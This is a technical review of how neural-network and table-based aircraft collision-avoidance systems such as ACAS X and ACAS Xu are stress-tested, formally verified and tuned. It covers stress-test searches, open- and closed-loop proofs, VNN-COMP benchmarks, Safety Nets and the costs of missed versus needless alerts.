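At each step the program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the event's probability density, so likely events score higher than unlikely ones. At the end it receives a fixed reward if there was an NMAC, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if there wasn't. The penalty guides the early search, because a path that ends with the aircraft 600 ft apart scores better than one that ends with them 6,000 ft apart. Once the program has found an NMAC, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely path to one.

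The FAA supplied the ACAS X software in a form that hid its internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore let their search program choose the seeds of the random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the program could replay them to return to a promising point and then try a different continuation. Because this method doesn't require knowing how the controller works, a tester could apply it unchanged to a neural network as well as to these table-based prototypes.

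| Search | Starting positions | Search runs per start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS Xa | 100 | 2,000 | NMACs from 18 starts |
| Three aircraft with ACAS Xa | 100 | 1,000 | NMACs from 25 starts |
| NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS II | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 NMACs from 10 starts |
| NMAC with TCAS II but not with ACAS Xa | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 NMACs from 22 starts |

In all four searches, every aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and error-free sensors, and the pilots obeyed first advisories after five seconds and later ones after three. When Lee and colleagues gave ordinary random simulation the same computing time on the two-aircraft problem, it found no NMACs.

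The three-aircraft search exposed a fault in coordination. The systems agree on directions in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally, that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

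The program steered each encounter towards an NMAC, so the 18% success rate in the first search cannot be read as a collision rate. The program may also have missed paths to an NMAC in the 82 unsuccessful searches, so they do not prove safety. The ranking by likelihood depends on how the simulated pilots behave. The simulator left out the effect of traffic advisories, which warn real pilots before they turn or climb towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues therefore considered some of the sudden manoeuvres rarer than their model predicted.

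They found it reassuring that the search produced 39% more NMACs for TCAS than for ACAS X, in line with random simulations. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the program kept the ten best paths from each start, so several NMACs may be variations of one encounter. The number of starts is a fairer measure, and the difference between 22 and 10 gives a *z* of 2.1, only just beyond what chance would easily produce.

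### Pilots and sensor errors

Pilot behaviour can matter more than the choice of system. Suppose a system reduces the risk ratio to 0.125 when pilots obey its advisories, but they ignore one in five. If an ignored advisory leaves the risk unchanged, the overall ratio is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.30. Better logic that cuts the ratio for obeyed advisories by 20%, to 0.10, lowers the overall ratio only to 0.28.

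Stroeve found a similar pattern in four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in an NMAC without a collision-avoidance system. In each encounter, both aircraft had the same system, either TCAS II or ACAS Xa. Variation in pilot response usually accounted for most of the remaining risk and mattered much more than the difference between the systems. A slow response could be worse than none. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 ft apart when both pilots responded normally, and 450 ft apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded late instead, the encounter ended in an NMAC.

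Sensor errors are harder to simulate because they can change the advisories. For altimeter errors, validation studies have often simulated each encounter once without errors and then added a random error to the final vertical separation. If the aircraft pass 250 ft apart vertically and the combined error has a standard deviation of 76 ft, this shortcut gives a 2.4% chance that the true separation is below 100 ft. The shortcut works if the errors would not have changed any advisory.

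Stroeve describes an ACAS Xa encounter in which errors changed the advisories. Both aircraft were descending, and only one pilot was following advisories. Without errors, the system reversed its first advisory to a climb after five seconds, and the aircraft passed 1,376 ft apart. Estimating the risk from that distance would give practically no chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). When Stroeve included the errors from the start of the simulation, the system sometimes told the pilot to descend faster instead, and an NMAC followed.

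Across the encounters with horizontal turns but no changes in vertical rate, simulating altimeter errors in full gave an NMAC probability 5.6% higher than the shortcut for TCAS II and 63% higher for ACAS Xa. The 63% increase is small in absolute terms because sensor errors added very little risk in those encounters. Stroeve suggests that developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the shortcut. A network trained to copy the table would inherit any such weakness, and a test with the same shortcut would probably miss it.

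Van Beek's results also suggest that ACAS Xa is generally more sensitive than TCAS II to assumptions about pilot reaction delay and altimeter error. Doubling the mean delay or the typical error roughly doubled the NMAC probability with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa still had the lower NMAC probability in most cases.

Sensors vary between uncrewed aircraft designs. NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concluded that each combination of sensor, aircraft and airspace needs its own risk-ratio assessment. An ASTM guide last updated in January 2026 calls for flight tests to validate the simulation models before developers use them to calculate risk ratios. Analysts may also deliberately simulate poor equipment. *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) set its final test cases at the minimum performance the standard allows, so its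 results may not describe typical operations.

### Failures that an average can hide

A system can have a good overall risk ratio and still perform poorly in one direction. Suppose 1,000 encounters with the intruder above and 1,000 with it below would all end in an NMAC without the system. With the system, 10 NMACs remain when the intruder is above and 250 when it is below. The overall ratio is 0.13, within a limit of 0.18, but the ratio for intruders below is 0.25.

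Van Beek found a less extreme difference of this kind, which a single average for each system would hide. In encounters where one aircraft levelled off before closest approach, TCAS II had a higher NMAC probability if that aircraft had been climbing than if it had been descending, while ACAS Xa had the opposite pattern. Both patterns reversed when the aircraft kept climbing or descending throughout.

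Some failures do not appear in the risk ratio. Besides last-moment advisories, ACAS Xu gives earlier guidance to help a remote pilot stay well clear of other traffic. Stroeve simulated two uncrewed aircraft on courses 45° apart at the same speed, with one following this guidance. That aircraft kept turning away and back without getting past the other. They came no closer than 1.4 km, so the encounter counts as safe, even though the guidance kept the aircraft from resuming its route.

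Rare faults are the hardest to detect. Suppose a network has a fault that always causes an NMAC, but only one encounter in a million triggers it. In 10 million encounters, the fault adds about ten NMACs to a total of roughly 1,472, which typically varies by 38 through chance. To detect the fault from the total alone, a tester would need more than a billion encounters for each controller. Bak and Tran had the same difficulty when they used random simulations to look for the faults that their backward search had found.

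## Proving that dangerous advisories cannot occur

A proof can rule out the rare faults that simulation tends to miss, because it covers every input in a region, including those between the points a tester would sample. Its value depends on what it proves. An open-loop check covers a single output of the network for given inputs, while a closed-loop check covers the whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's motion and therefore the next inputs.

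### Searching every input in a region

An open-loop check asks whether any input in a region produces a forbidden output. Suppose a network *N* must not advise clear of conflict (COC) in some region, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. The property fails if some input **x** satisfies

$$\mathbf{l} \le \mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{y} = N(\mathbf{x}), \qquad y_{\text{COC}} \le y_a \ \text{for every advisory } a$$

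where **l** and **u** are the limits of the region and **y** holds the five scores.

Verifying the network is difficult because each of its units outputs either its weighted sum or zero. If the case for every unit were fixed, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

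*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids most of these case splits. Julian and colleagues later used it in the 2019 search for dangerous advisories. The program lets a unit's output temporarily disagree with its input. It finds values that satisfy the linear equations, then repairs the units that disagree. A repair may violate other constraints, which the program then repairs too. It splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's sum is positive and one where its output is zero, only after repairing the same unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. If a unit's sum must lie between 1 and 4, for example, the unit is always active and needs no split. After the program had split on about a tenth of the units, the narrowed ranges often settled all the others.

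The program's proofs have a small gap because it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but could not rule out that one had affected a result.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

They tested ten properties on the 45 prototype networks.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | COC's score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, undecided on 4 |
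| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | COC never has the worst score | 36 | Failed on 35, held on 1 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching head-on | COC is never the advisory | 42 | Held on all |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower | COC is never the advisory | 42 | Held on all |
| 5 | Intruder very near, ahead and to the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Distant intruder, to the side or behind | COC | 1 | Held |
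| 7 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 seconds | No strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8 | As in property 7, with the intruder behind and weak left as the previous advisory | Weak left or COC | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, ahead and to the right, with weak right as the previous advisory | Strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Distant intruder, to the left or behind | COC | 1 | Held |

Properties 3 and 4 test for missed and dropped alerts. Both place the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away and within about 3.4° of straight ahead. Katz, Barrett and colleagues excluded three networks, which are used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict (COC) and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds.

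Property 3 is less reassuring than it seems, because it requires an alert where a turn could not prevent an NMAC. The ownship flies at 980 ft per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they close at 1,940 ft per second or faster. They come within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, which is too soon for any turn to help. If vertical separation lasts another five seconds, the aircraft will have passed each other before they lose it, so there is no NMAC for a turn to prevent.

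Property 4 is a better test. The aircraft close at 200 to 500 ft per second, which leaves between 2 and 6.5 seconds before they are within 500 ft of each other. In 6.5 seconds, an ownship flying at 1,000 ft per second can move about 1,100 ft sideways by making a strong turn. But the property covers only exactly parallel courses, so the proof does not apply if they differ by even one degree.

In Property 5, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is already occurring. The intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, and the network tested is the one for a tau of zero, when vertical separation has been lost. Property 9 leaves more time because the intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 ft away on the right. It requires the controller to reverse a weak right turn, and the network passed.

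Property 2 failed on almost every network. It covers cases where the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and flying at no more than 60 ft per second, while the ownship flies at 1,145 ft per second or more. COC would usually be right in these cases, and the property requires only that it not rank last of the five advisories. The property therefore doesn't test for missed alerts, and a violation could mean a needless one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues judged the failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and all 36 networks tested run after an alert. The penalty for ending an alert early would have this effect whenever the ownship was heading for the intruder.

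Property 8 failed because of a real error in the network. The program found an input for which the network disagreed with the score table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the network. The aircraft would have stayed vertically separated for another 100 seconds, so the controller would have had plenty of time to recover.

### Faster tools

These properties have become a standard test for verification software. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an ACAS Xu benchmark of 186 problems, covering properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Each tool had 116 seconds per problem, whereas in 2017 Reluplex's successful proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000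 parameters each, are now small for the competition, where the largest network in 2025 had 138 million.

The benchmark is designed to compare verification tools, not to assess the controller. It includes the three networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues left out when they checked properties 3 and 4, and clear-of-conflict (COC) may be the right advice for those networks.

The overall winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network to the scores. If the bounds settle the question, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into parts and repeats the process, handling many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

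For the first time, the organisers also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but satisfied it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. Near a border between advisories, the same network could therefore give different advice on a test computer and on an aircraft. Under the stricter scoring, three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One longer-term goal of Kaulen and colleagues is to require tools to produce a proof whenever they declare a property safe. The competition ran again in Lisbon in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

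### How often a property fails

A yes-or-no answer does not show whether a property fails at one point or everywhere. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, calculate upper and lower limits on the probability that a property holds when the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution. Their program divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower limit, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is the upper limit. To use fewer boxes, it samples points near the border between safe and unsafe inputs and places its cuts there.

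The method was applied to property 2 on nine ACAS Xu networks. For the network used when the previous advisory is weak right and tau is zero, the property held with a probability between 92.3% and 97.2%. The program took about three minutes, while a simpler method of dividing the space had not finished after two hours.

Li and colleagues describe an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest score, but the lowest score is the best in these networks, and the original property forbids COC from having the highest. Taken literally, their version would count the normal advice for a distant, slower intruder as a failure. This appears to be a slip in the description, because they put the unsafe share at no more than 1.5% for the network that runs after COC at a tau of 40 seconds, whereas COC should be the advisory in most such states. On either reading, the percentages do not measure how often the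 networks miss an alert, and the bell-shaped distribution is not a model of air traffic.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer call properties like these "sanity checks" because a controller can satisfy all of them and still steer into an intruder. For example, none of the ten properties covers Bak and Tran's tail chase, in which the harm built up over successive seconds of turning. Closed-loop tools have their own competition, which Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe as complementary to the one for open-loop tools.

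For VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer worked out every state an encounter could reach. They divided the state space into small cells and used the verification tool ReluVal to list every advisory the networks could give within each cell. Another program started from every cell where an encounter could begin. It moved each cell forward one second under each of its possible advisories and marked every cell the result touched. It repeated this step until the marked cells included an NMAC or the set of marked cells stopped changing. If the set stops changing without including an NMAC, later steps cannot add new states, so the encounter stays safe indefinitely.

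The method overestimates what can happen in two ways. It treats any advisory found in a cell as possible anywhere in that cell, and it marks a whole cell as reachable even if the aircraft could reach only a corner of it. Both errors can only add reachable states, so if the method finds no reachable NMAC, it proves that none can occur. If it does find one, the controller may have a real fault or the cells may be too coarse.

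### What the VerticalCAS proof tolerates

VerticalCAS needed 653,600 cells, which were smallest where the aircraft were close in altitude. ReluVal processed more than 50 million queries in about five and a half hours of processor time.

The proof also needs limits on how the aircraft move. The score table gives unlikely manoeuvres little weight, but a proof must cover every manoeuvre in its model. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore began with a narrow model and widened it, keeping the intruder level throughout. In the narrowest version, the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 ft/s² after an ordinary advisory, at exactly 13.4 ft/s² after a strengthened one, and at no more than 3 ft/s² under COC. They then allowed each figure to vary by an amount δ.

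| δ (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Smallest separation once the set stops changing | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | Not reached | No |

At a δ of 5, the guaranteed separation exceeds the NMAC limit by only one foot. The proof then allows accelerations of 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s² in ordinary climbs and descents, a slightly wider range than in the score table's model. Under COC, when the pilot has no instruction to follow, the proof's limit is tighter than the table's, as described earlier, so the proof is weakest there.

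The proof for pilot delays of up to three seconds needed the rule against a second reversal and assumed a δ of zero, so it does not cover a pilot who is both slow and imprecise. It also does not cover the five-second delay that the international standard assumes for a first response.

### What the HorizontalCAS proof tolerates

Turns were harder to analyse, and the analysis of HorizontalCAS took 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Range and bearing made the overestimates too large, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained new networks that receive the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side. Unlike bearing, these distances do not jump when an intruder crosses behind the ownship, so the proof does not cover networks with the jump that Bak and Tran suspected of causing an NMAC.

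The proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft if the ownship turned at exactly 1.5° per second for a weak advisory and 3.5° per second for a strong one, and both aircraft otherwise flew straight. The proof failed when these assumptions were relaxed slightly.

Even the networks retrained with a lower alerting penalty could tolerate intruder turn rates of only 0.2° per second. At that rate, an intruder can turn 12° in a minute, while the model behind the score table lets it turn 60°. The proof also depends on the intruder being slower than the ownship. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, the overestimates let the intruder get closer at each step until it reached an NMAC. They note that the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that manoeuvres as well as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship down.

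The proof also failed when it allowed for sensor errors. With these errors, the networks could advise both strong left and strong right in the same cell, so the method could not rule out endless reversals. Including the errors made the calculation take about 100 times as long.

### Putting a limit on the probability of an NMAC

Reachability analysis reports an NMAC as reachable even if it would take an extraordinary run of bad luck. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with an upper limit on the probability. They again divided the space into cells and listed the possible advisories in each. Let *A_c* be the advisories possible in cell *c*, *p_i* the probability of outcome *i* (a particular combination of accelerations, for example), and *C_i(a)* the cells that this outcome could lead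 to after advisory *a*. The limit for cell *c* is then

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_i p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(a)} P(c')$$

with *P* set to one for any cell that overlaps an NMAC. Both maximums are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the worst advisory the network could give anywhere in the cell, followed by the worst cell that each outcome could reach.

Suppose a network could advise either a climb or COC in some cell, and each advisory has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. After a climb, the worst cells these outcomes can lead to have limits of 0, 0.01 and 0.05, for a weighted average of 0.0175. After COC, the limits are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, for a weighted average of 0.13. The cell's limit is the larger of the two, 0.13, even if the network advises COC only in one small corner of the cell.

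Coarse cells can therefore make a safe controller look dangerous. To reduce this effect, the program starts with a single cell for the whole space and keeps dividing any cell that contains more than one advisory, down to a minimum size. It first runs the network at a cell's corners. If the advisories there differ, it divides the cell without a slow call to the verification tool. This produces small cells along the borders between advisories and large ones elsewhere.

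Katz, Julian and colleagues applied the method to networks loosely inspired by ACAS X and obtained limits they considered meaningful. Such a limit applies to every starting state in a cell, whereas a simulated NMAC rate depends on which encounters the tester samples. However, the limit depends on the assumed probability of each manoeuvre, so the true risk can exceed it if real pilots respond late more often than assumed.

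### A proof based on safe advisories

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a set of rules instead of tracking the encounter second by second. The rules, called an envelope, specify which advisories are acceptable in each state. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved that an aircraft staying within such an envelope avoids NMACs indefinitely. Their proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. The proof relies on a condition, called the invariant, that is true at the start and stays true after every acceptable advisory.

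With that proof in hand, the network needs only an open-loop check. For every state *s*,

$$\text{Invariant}(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Acceptable}(s, N(s))$$

If this holds, the network never leaves the envelope and has the same guarantee, with no time limit. The 2019 search for "safeable" advisories used a similar idea but relied on straight-line approximations. Teuber and colleagues also start with these, then check any apparent fault against the exact curves. The rules combine so many conditions that a simple method could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues grouped the conditions that apply to the same inputs and needed about 19,000.

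The VerticalCAS networks were tested with an intruder in level flight and 6 to 40 seconds until the loss of horizontal separation. These results are for the eight networks that run after an alert.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with a dangerous alert |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 |
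| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 |

The number of regions depends on how the network divides its inputs and does not measure risk. The two safe results apply only to an intruder in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found dangerous alerts from those two networks too.

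One of their examples is a wrong-way reversal. After advising a climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the network advised a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, with a harder pull, and an NMAC followed six seconds later. A different advisory would have prevented it. Such a late reversal is dangerous because the ownship has little time to move away from the height at which the reversal began. If it is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min and the pilot responds at once with a pull of a third of gravity, it is only about 33 ft below that height after six seconds. If it had kept climbing, it would have been 150 ft above that height.

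These findings do not necessarily contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe against a level intruder. That proof covered only states that an encounter could reach from its beginning. Teuber and colleagues considered every state from which an NMAC was still avoidable, even if the controller would never let an encounter reach it. They also allowed the ownship to climb or descend at up to 6,000 ft/min, compared with 2,500 in the earlier proof, and tested larger networks. A dangerous state that the controller normally avoids could still matter if a pilot ignores an advisory or the system detects an intruder late.

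The method does not check for missed or dropped alerts, because Teuber and colleagues followed Jeannin and colleagues in ignoring COC advisories. A network could drop an alert when it was most needed and still count as safe. In the 2019 search, two thirds of the dangerous advisories were COC.

### When the table itself is unsafe

Jeannin and colleagues also applied their analysis to the ACAS X score table and, according to Teuber and colleagues, showed that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe. A network that reproduced that table perfectly would have given the same unsafe advice, so matching a table does not by itself prove that a controller is safe.

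"Unsafe" here means that some motion the model permits, however unlikely, leads to an avoidable NMAC. The score table was never designed to rule out every such case, because its scores balance risk against the disruption that alerts cause. A table can therefore fail the proof and still greatly reduce NMACs in simulation. The finding also concerns an early version, and the current standard may differ.

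### Safety Nets

Agreement with the table is still useful if regulators accept the table as the specification. The Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues guarantee this agreement at every grid point. After training, a program runs the networks on every state in the table and stores each state where their advisory differs from the table's, along with the table's advisory. In flight, the controller first checks whether the current state is stored. If it is, the controller issues the stored advisory, and otherwise it runs the network.

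| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. The exceptions make up almost all of the VerticalCAS total, partly because the researchers stored them in a bulky format that takes about 280 bytes per state. They estimate a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. Speed is not a problem either, since each advisory took less than 50 millionths of a second on average on a workstation processor.

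The guarantee does not depend on the network's quality. A worse network produces a longer list of exceptions, but the combined system still matches the table. But a version for real aircraft would need much more space. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one section of a full ACAS Xu table would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

The main limit is that the guarantee covers only the grid points, and real states nearly always fall between them. The controller rounds each measured state to the nearest grid point and gives the table's advice for that point, which may not suit the actual encounter. HorizontalCAS has 41 bearing values, about 9° apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°. For an intruder 10,000 ft away, that moves its position sideways by nearly 800 ft, more than the horizontal limit for an NMAC. Christensen and colleagues leave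 extending the guarantee to states between the grid points for future work.

An earlier version of the idea did cover that space. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), which Christensen and colleagues describe, Damour and colleagues divided the inputs into boxes with the table's grid points as boundaries. For each box, they used verification tools to check whether every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table, and they stored the table's entries for any box that failed. The stored entries took up at most 162 kB, while the networks needed at least 122 MB. The analysis used 304,000 boxes but covered only one pair of speeds, 438 and 414 ft per second, and a tau of zero.

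## How designers and regulators weight the directions of failure

A Safety Net corrects every mismatch at a grid point, whatever its direction. Other networks retain some mismatches, so their designers must decide which ones matter most. A missed alert can lead to deaths, while a needless one usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet and takes some of the crew's attention. Designers therefore have good reason to prefer needless alerts to missed ones, but how strongly depends on how often alerts cause harm and whether pilots still follow them.

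### The basic cost rule

An alert is justified, as explained earlier, when it lowers the risk of an NMAC by enough to cover its cost. Let *M* be the cost of an NMAC, *A* the cost of an alert and *p* the probability of an NMAC if the controller stays silent. If the alert always prevents the NMAC, it saves *pM* on average, so the controller should alert when

$$p > \frac{A}{M}$$

If the penalty for an NMAC is 1,000 times the penalty for an alert, *A*, the threshold for alerting is a 0.1% chance of an NMAC. In 10,000 encounters that each have a 0.5% chance of an NMAC, never alerting would lead to about 50 NMACs and a total penalty of 50,000*A*. Alerting every time would bring a total penalty of 10,000*A*, a fifth as much, even though about 9,950 of the alerts would be needless. A high share of needless alerts, such as the 80% or more that Rosenkrans reported for TCAS II, therefore doesn't prove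 that the threshold is too low.

Real alerts sometimes fail, and some make matters worse. Let *u* be the share of NMACs that still happen despite an alert, and *i* the probability that an alert induces an NMAC in an encounter that would have been safe. With an alert, the probability of an NMAC is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*i*. The controller should now alert when

$$p > \frac{A/M + i}{1 - u + i}$$

The table below keeps *A*/*M* at 0.001 and varies the other two quantities.

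| Share of NMACs not prevented (*u*) | Chance of inducing an NMAC (*i*) | Alert when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.21% |

A system that fails half the time should still alert at a low probability, because a failed alert leaves the crew little worse off. A small chance of inducing an NMAC raises the threshold much more, since every needless alert exposes a safe encounter to that chance. In the last row, the threshold would be 1.1% even if alerts did not burden the crew at all. The same reasoning supports a TCAS II rule that Katz and colleagues describe. The system gives no resolution advisory when its estimate of an intruder's track is very uncertain. Advice based on a poor track is more likely to point the wrong way.

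The rule also assumes that the controller has to decide now. Suppose *p* is 5%, but a few seconds later it will be clear whether the danger is real. Let *u*₁ be the share of NMACs that an immediate alert fails to prevent, and *u*₂ the share for a later alert. Leaving induced NMACs aside, an immediate alert costs *A* + *pMu*₁ on average. Waiting costs *p*(*A* + *Mu*₂), because the controller then alerts only in the dangerous encounters. Waiting is cheaper when

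$$u_2 - u_1 < \frac{(1-p)A}{pM}$$

With the penalty for an NMAC still 1,000 times that for an alert, the right-hand side is 0.019, so waiting is better only if it raises the failure rate by less than 1.9 percentage points. That may well be true far from the intruder, but close in, waiting a few seconds can raise it by much more.

### From costs to rewards

The score table makes this comparison for every state and every second. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X rewards penalise strengthening an advisory, as well as NMACs, alerts and reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer's VerticalCAS rewards also penalise weakening an advisory and sending the ownship through the intruder's altitude. Each penalty discourages one kind of failure but can make another more likely.

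| Penalised event | What the penalty discourages | What it can make more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any alert | Needless alerts | Missed or late alerts |
| Strengthening | Abrupt manoeuvres | Advice that stays too weak |
| Weakening | Advice that eases off too soon | A stronger manoeuvre than the encounter needs |
| Reversal | Contradictory instructions | A wrong-way advisory that continues |
| Crossing | Passing through the intruder's height | A non-crossing manoeuvre that gives less separation |

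For example, suppose the penalty for a reversal is ten times the penalty for an alert, and the penalty for an NMAC is still 1,000 times the penalty for an alert. A controller that has already advised a climb will then switch to a descent only if this lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. This threshold prevents needless reversals, but it also makes the controller less likely to correct a first advisory that was wrong.

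The developers tuned the weights until the system behaved acceptably overall, rather than deriving them from a measured value of a crew's time or trust. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month cycle in which the ACAS X team simulated the logic, checked the results against safety and operational measures, and adjusted the logic by hand or with an optimiser. The operational measures included alerts in encounters that posed no danger, large changes in vertical rate, reversals and crossings. The balance also had to satisfy the FAA, European air traffic researchers, equipment makers and pilots' associations. Researchers have developed ways to infer these groups' preferences from their choices between alternatives. Because the weights were tuned this way, the ratio of penalties in the finished table does not mean that a certain number of needless alerts is as bad as one collision.

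Designers accept some missed alerts where a manoeuvre that avoids the intruder could end in a crash. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017), its guidance on approving TCAS II installations, rules out "descend" advisories below 1,000 ft above the ground when the aircraft is descending and below 1,200 ft when it is climbing. For advisories to descend faster, the limits are 1,450 and 1,650 ft respectively. TCAS stops giving resolution advisories altogether when a wind shear or terrain warning sounds at the same time as a TCAS announcement.

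### Why needless alerts cost safety

TCAS II already gives many needless alerts, which erode crews' trust. Lee and colleagues expected the number of these alerts to rise sharply as traffic grew denser.

A small loss of trust can cancel a large technical improvement. Let *c* be the share of advisories that pilots follow, and assume that an ignored advisory leaves the risk unchanged. Ignoring induced NMACs, the share of NMACs that remain is

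$$1 - c(1-u)$$

If pilots comply with 95% of advisories, and 10% of NMACs still occur when they comply and all occur when they don't, 14.5% remain overall. Suppose a more sensitive controller halves the 10% to 5%, but its extra alerts reduce compliance to 90%. The total is still 14.5%. A simulation that assumes full compliance would show half as many NMACs with the more sensitive controller, even though it would be no safer in service.

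In the Boston radar data that Zeitlin and colleagues cited, most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly to advisories. Yet the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires crews to respond immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. To try to close one gap between rule and practice, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, issued *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), which told manufacturers to remove from flight manuals any allowance for having the other aircraft in sight where this could contradict an advisory. A pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path. But the stricter the duty to comply, the more damage a wrong-way advisory can do, because a crew that doubts it must usually fly it anyway.

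A crew that ignores an advisory can also endanger the other aircraft, because coordination has already limited that aircraft's options. According to training guidance in EASA's *NPA 2023-04* (2023), a proposal to allow ACAS Xa in Europe, a crew's failure to respond makes the other aircraft's system less effective than it would be if the first aircraft had no system.

Crews sometimes deal with needless resolution advisories by switching resolution advisories off. The same guidance says that crews can expect needless advisories when aircraft use parallel runways less than 1,200 ft apart, and gives this as a reason to select traffic-advisory-only mode where airspace rules permit. An aircraft in that mode gets no instruction if a real conflict develops, so needless advisories can lead to the loss of a necessary one.

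A better model of the encounter can reduce missed and needless alerts at the same time. ICAO reported that in simulations ACAS Xa lowered the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% and also produced fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer reversals. ACAS X also has special modes to prevent unwanted alerts during parallel approaches. EASA accepted that ACAS Xa would improve safety overall, but judged the gain over TCAS II too small to justify making it compulsory. A neural network that copies the ACAS Xa table imperfectly could lose some of the reduction in both kinds of error.

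Operational monitoring reveals needless alerts more readily than missed ones. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a message whenever they generate a resolution advisory. Researchers and regulators collect these messages, and ACAS X developers used the findings to greatly reduce unwanted alerts. A missed advisory produces no message, so analysts would have to find the encounter in radar tracks and determine that the system should have alerted. A designer who tunes a controller mainly on these messages will see more evidence for raising the alert threshold than for lowering it.

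### What the training loss penalises

The rewards determine the table's scores, and a second set of weights, in the training loss, determines how well a network reproduces them. Training minimises this loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the table's. The usual loss is the squared error, which penalises a score that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount.

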